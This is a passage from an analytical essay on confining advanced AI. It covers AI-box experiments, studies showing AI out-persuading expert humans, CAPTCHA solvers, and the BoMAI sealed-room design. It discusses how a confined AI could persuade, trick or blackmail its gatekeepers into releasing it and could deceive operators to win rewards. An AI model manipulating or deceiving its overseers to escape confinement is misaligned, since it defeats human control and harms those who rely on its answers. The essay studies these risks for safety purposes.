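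Yudkowsky later reported three more games for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Three releases in five games are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Other people have since played the game with mixed results, and one amateur reported that none of several cautious gatekeepers would let out even a disabled fragment of the AI. Yudkowsky rightly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that some people can be persuaded even though they can't imagine it, but they give no usable estimate of e, because the gatekeepers were self-selected, the persuader was human, and releasing the AI had no consequences beyond losing a small bet.

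A case outside any game occurred in 2022. Google had asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to investigate whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that Lemoine began to suspect the model was sentient while talking to it, and eventually decided that it was. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens among testers. But LaMDA was far weaker than current models, and Lemoine was talking to it to assess it, which is close to a gatekeeper's job.

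### Experiments on persuasion

Controlled experiments measure something milder than release, usually a change of opinion, but they have much larger samples. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes one by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or other people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, or odds of about 1.8 to 1.

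This suggests that an AI would benefit from knowing its gatekeeper, but a far larger study found that personal information made little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked to 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants afterwards rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. Personal information added 0.43 points to the shift in agreement on average, and never more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the shift more, from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. When it chose among the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop,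 the shift rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

The newest experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

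| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, AI also raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. Most of this evidence concerns text, but *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found a significant effect in spoken conversations,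 though with only 24 participants.

These participants weren't guarding anything or told to resist, and they lost nothing by changing their opinions about UK policy. An average shift of 13 points also doesn't show how many people would do something they had promised never to do, and a gatekeeper's security depends on those few. The results do show how misleading a test with a weak persuader can be. An estimate of how far a conversation can move people, based on world-champion debaters, would have been too low even for the AI systems available at the time.

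### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The 2026 experiments give good evidence that restricting the length and speed of an AI's replies makes it less persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, probably because it could fit only about 12 factual claims into a conversation instead of 37. Operators could easily impose the same restriction on a confined AI.

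It would not protect them much, though. With less than a fifth as much text, the AI still moved people by about 10 points, down from 14.

Persuasion also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This supports making gatekeepers wait before they can act on a decision to release the AI. The wait might have to be long, since 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month in the 2025 study. The AI would also have to stay silent during the wait, because nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Without an enforced delay, fading doesn't help, because a gatekeeper could release the AI as soon as they are convinced.

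There are also theoretical reasons to expect a ceiling on persuasion. The 2025 paper mentions influential theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. A commenter on Christiano's 2010 post similarly argued that words and diagrams on a page, read slowly, don't carry enough information to take over any reader rapidly and reliably. Someone replied that people had already written such texts and called them bibles. The reply has some force, because an AI only needs a text that works on its gatekeeper, not on every reader.

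However, persuasiveness has so far increased with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the two, and finds that weak persuaders often leave people more attached to their original view. In the 2025 study, persuasiveness grew slowly, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A forecast based on model size could therefore miss a sudden jump.

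*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) goes further, arguing that an AI received in a message from space would be unsafe to run even on an isolated computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. A sufficiently intelligent AI, it argues, could persuade or trick its human keepers, who go home after work with their own feelings about what they have seen. That conclusion is as unproved as the gatekeeper's confidence. The experiments support a more modest claim, that AI already persuades better than skilled people in text and is probably still improving. Even if there is a limit to persuasion, it would have to be very low to make confinement safe. If the best possible persuader had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success in each conversation, the chance of a release over 1,000 independent conversations would still be 63%.

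### CAPTCHA, a formal bet on what machines cannot do

Computer scientists have tried before to base security on a gap between people and machines, using formal definitions. A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading a distorted word, that websites use to keep out automated programs. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) begins by defining a hard AI problem as one that meets two conditions. No current program solves more than a stated fraction of instances within a stated time, and the AI community agrees that a program that did would be hard to find. The definition is precise except for the second condition, which is a matter of opinion.

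A test counts as a CAPTCHA if most people pass it and any program that passes it too often could be used to solve a hard AI problem. The second condition is a reduction. The definition also follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know everything about the test except the random choices made for each visitor. Persuasion has no reduction and no agreed hard problem to base one on, so a security argument about it has much weaker support than CAPTCHA's had.

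Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI problems behind CAPTCHAs also have no equivalent of a longer key, and they propose repeating the test instead. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes cuts its success rate to 1%, while people who pass 90% of the time still succeed 81% of the time. With enough repetitions and some allowance for mistakes, a website can widen the gap between people and programs to nearly 100%, but only if people pass a single test more often than programs do.

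The common CAPTCHAs are no longer easier for people than for programs. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) recounts how programs went from solving about 71% of Google's image challenges to 83%. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) measured people's accuracy on Google's image challenges at about 81%, and found that programs could beat people in speed and accuracy on every type of test it compared. Repeating the test makes this worse. At those rates, a person would get ten in a row right 12% of the time and a program 16%.

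Designers responded with harder puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) left out distorted text because simple programs could already read it, and tested AI agents on interactive puzzles. People solved these 93.3% of the time, and every agent did far worse. In March 2026, however, *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* reported that a specially trained model solved 84.2% of a different set of puzzles, while general-purpose models solved 57% to 60%.

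Salman and Bicakci then built a solver that improves with use. It combines a fast image detector with a slower model that can reason about unfamiliar pictures. When they altered the images to fool the detector, its accuracy fell to 0%, but the slower model still recognised most of the pictures, and the solver used those answers to retrain the detector. In a simulated year of monthly attacks, the solver recovered every time. They conclude that people who design defences are too optimistic if they assume that a failing program will keep failing. It is likewise too optimistic to assume that a gatekeeper who has refused an AI many times will keep refusing, if the AI can learn from each refusal.

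Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that many AI researchers expected machines to eventually solve all problems of the kind used in CAPTCHAs. They saw an advantage in this, since whoever broke a CAPTCHA would have advanced AI. They also pointed out that a website needs an answer within a short time, so its owner can switch to a new test when the old one fails, and the failure doesn't affect earlier visitors. This made CAPTCHA a sensible bet for websites. But operators who relied on a gatekeeper to confine an AI would discover the failure only after the AI was out.

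### Answers that only a machine reads

Operators could avoid betting on people's resistance to persuasion by ensuring that nobody reads anything the AI is free to write, as in Christiano's box. A computer can check any proof the AI supplies, so people need to see only whether it is valid. This addresses the concern of a commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, who worried that dozens of people would have to read the proof and that each would be exposed to manipulation.

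This removes the persuasion assumption, but only for questions whose answers a program can check. To go beyond those questions, another commenter proposed having the AI write a textbook on how to build a friendly AI, so that researchers could learn the theory and do the work themselves. To guard against manipulation, the first readers would write a new textbook for a second group, and so on, hoping that any trick in the original would break along the way. Christiano replied that a textbook able to take over its readers could also make them write an equally destructive one. Rewriting would probably remove tricks that depend on exact wording, but not a false theory that every group found convincing, and the first group would still have to read the original.

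### A sealed room for the reader

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep the human reader and try to take away the AI's reason for wanting to get out. Their design, called BoMAI, works in episodes:

1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks.
2. The AI displays text. At each step the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
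3. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but this ends the episode first, and every remaining reward is 0.
4. The AI chooses its text to maximise its total reward in the current episode and ignores all later ones.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps. An AI that persuades the operator to leave after 40 gives up as many as 60 points. The operator's later actions outside come too late to change the total, so the AI gains nothing by influencing them. The argument therefore holds even if the operator is very easy to persuade.

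Its weak point is that the AI has to learn how its rewards work and could get this wrong. It might come to believe that its reward is a number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits everything the AI has seen as well as the true one does. But an AI with this belief would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging for someone to tamper with the memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model of the world benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the AI's actions in the same episode caused.

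A penalty on memory steers the AI towards benign models. Before seeing any evidence, the AI multiplies each model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the memory the model needs to predict events within an episode. If β is 1/2, needing ten more units of memory cuts a model's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

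The proof combines three statements. After enough episodes, the model that the AI relies on predicts accurately. If the penalty is severe enough, that model also ends up needing no more memory than a perfectly accurate one, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like. Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the perfectly accurate one. Together, these imply that the AI ends up with a benign model, again with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like.

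The third statement is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. The intuition is that simulating the room and the outside world together takes more memory than simulating the room alone. As preliminary support, they looked at programs that had learned to play simple games and control simulated robots. A task with two state variables needed a network layer of 20 units, and one with 24 needed 400. These results fit the intuition, but they are far from proving the general claim about every accurate model.

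This is a theorem with a stated premise, which no gatekeeper can offer. Unlike a hardness assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption concerns how one particular AI forms its beliefs, and the theorem also relies on that AI caring only about the current episode. Cryptographers avoid such assumptions about an attacker's aims and methods. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model trained in some other way. No real computer could run the AI it requires, which must weigh an enormous range of possible worlds, including the true one.

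The theorem also guarantees only eventual safety, whereas a cipher's guarantee holds from the first message. The theorem doesn't bound the number of episodes before the AI becomes safe. For that early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

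The room also has to let nothing out during an episode. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two layers of concrete, with a near-vacuum between layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and a leak of air into either vacuum erases the computer's memory and sets off explosives. They also try to derive a complete list of channels from physics, whereas Lampson gave only examples. Their list has four kinds: waves through matter, pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves. They consider vibration through the solid supports the hardest to block and leave part of that engineering problem open.

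The design protects the outside world least after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the AI could blackmail the operator by threatening a disaster outside. They answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the AI can act outside only through the operator. Mistaken trust is harder to deal with. The operator rewards answers that seem right, so the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only where the operator can tell the difference. The 2025 persuasion study found that choosing replies for their predicted effect on people's opinions made models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

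Cohen and colleagues accept that the AI may deceive its operators, but don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and send in a better-informed team to question the AI again. That is reasonable if the mistake leads to a failed laboratory experiment, but less so if it leads to a harmful medical treatment that thousands of patients receive before anyone notices the error. The AI could cause that harm without having any interest in what happens outside the room.
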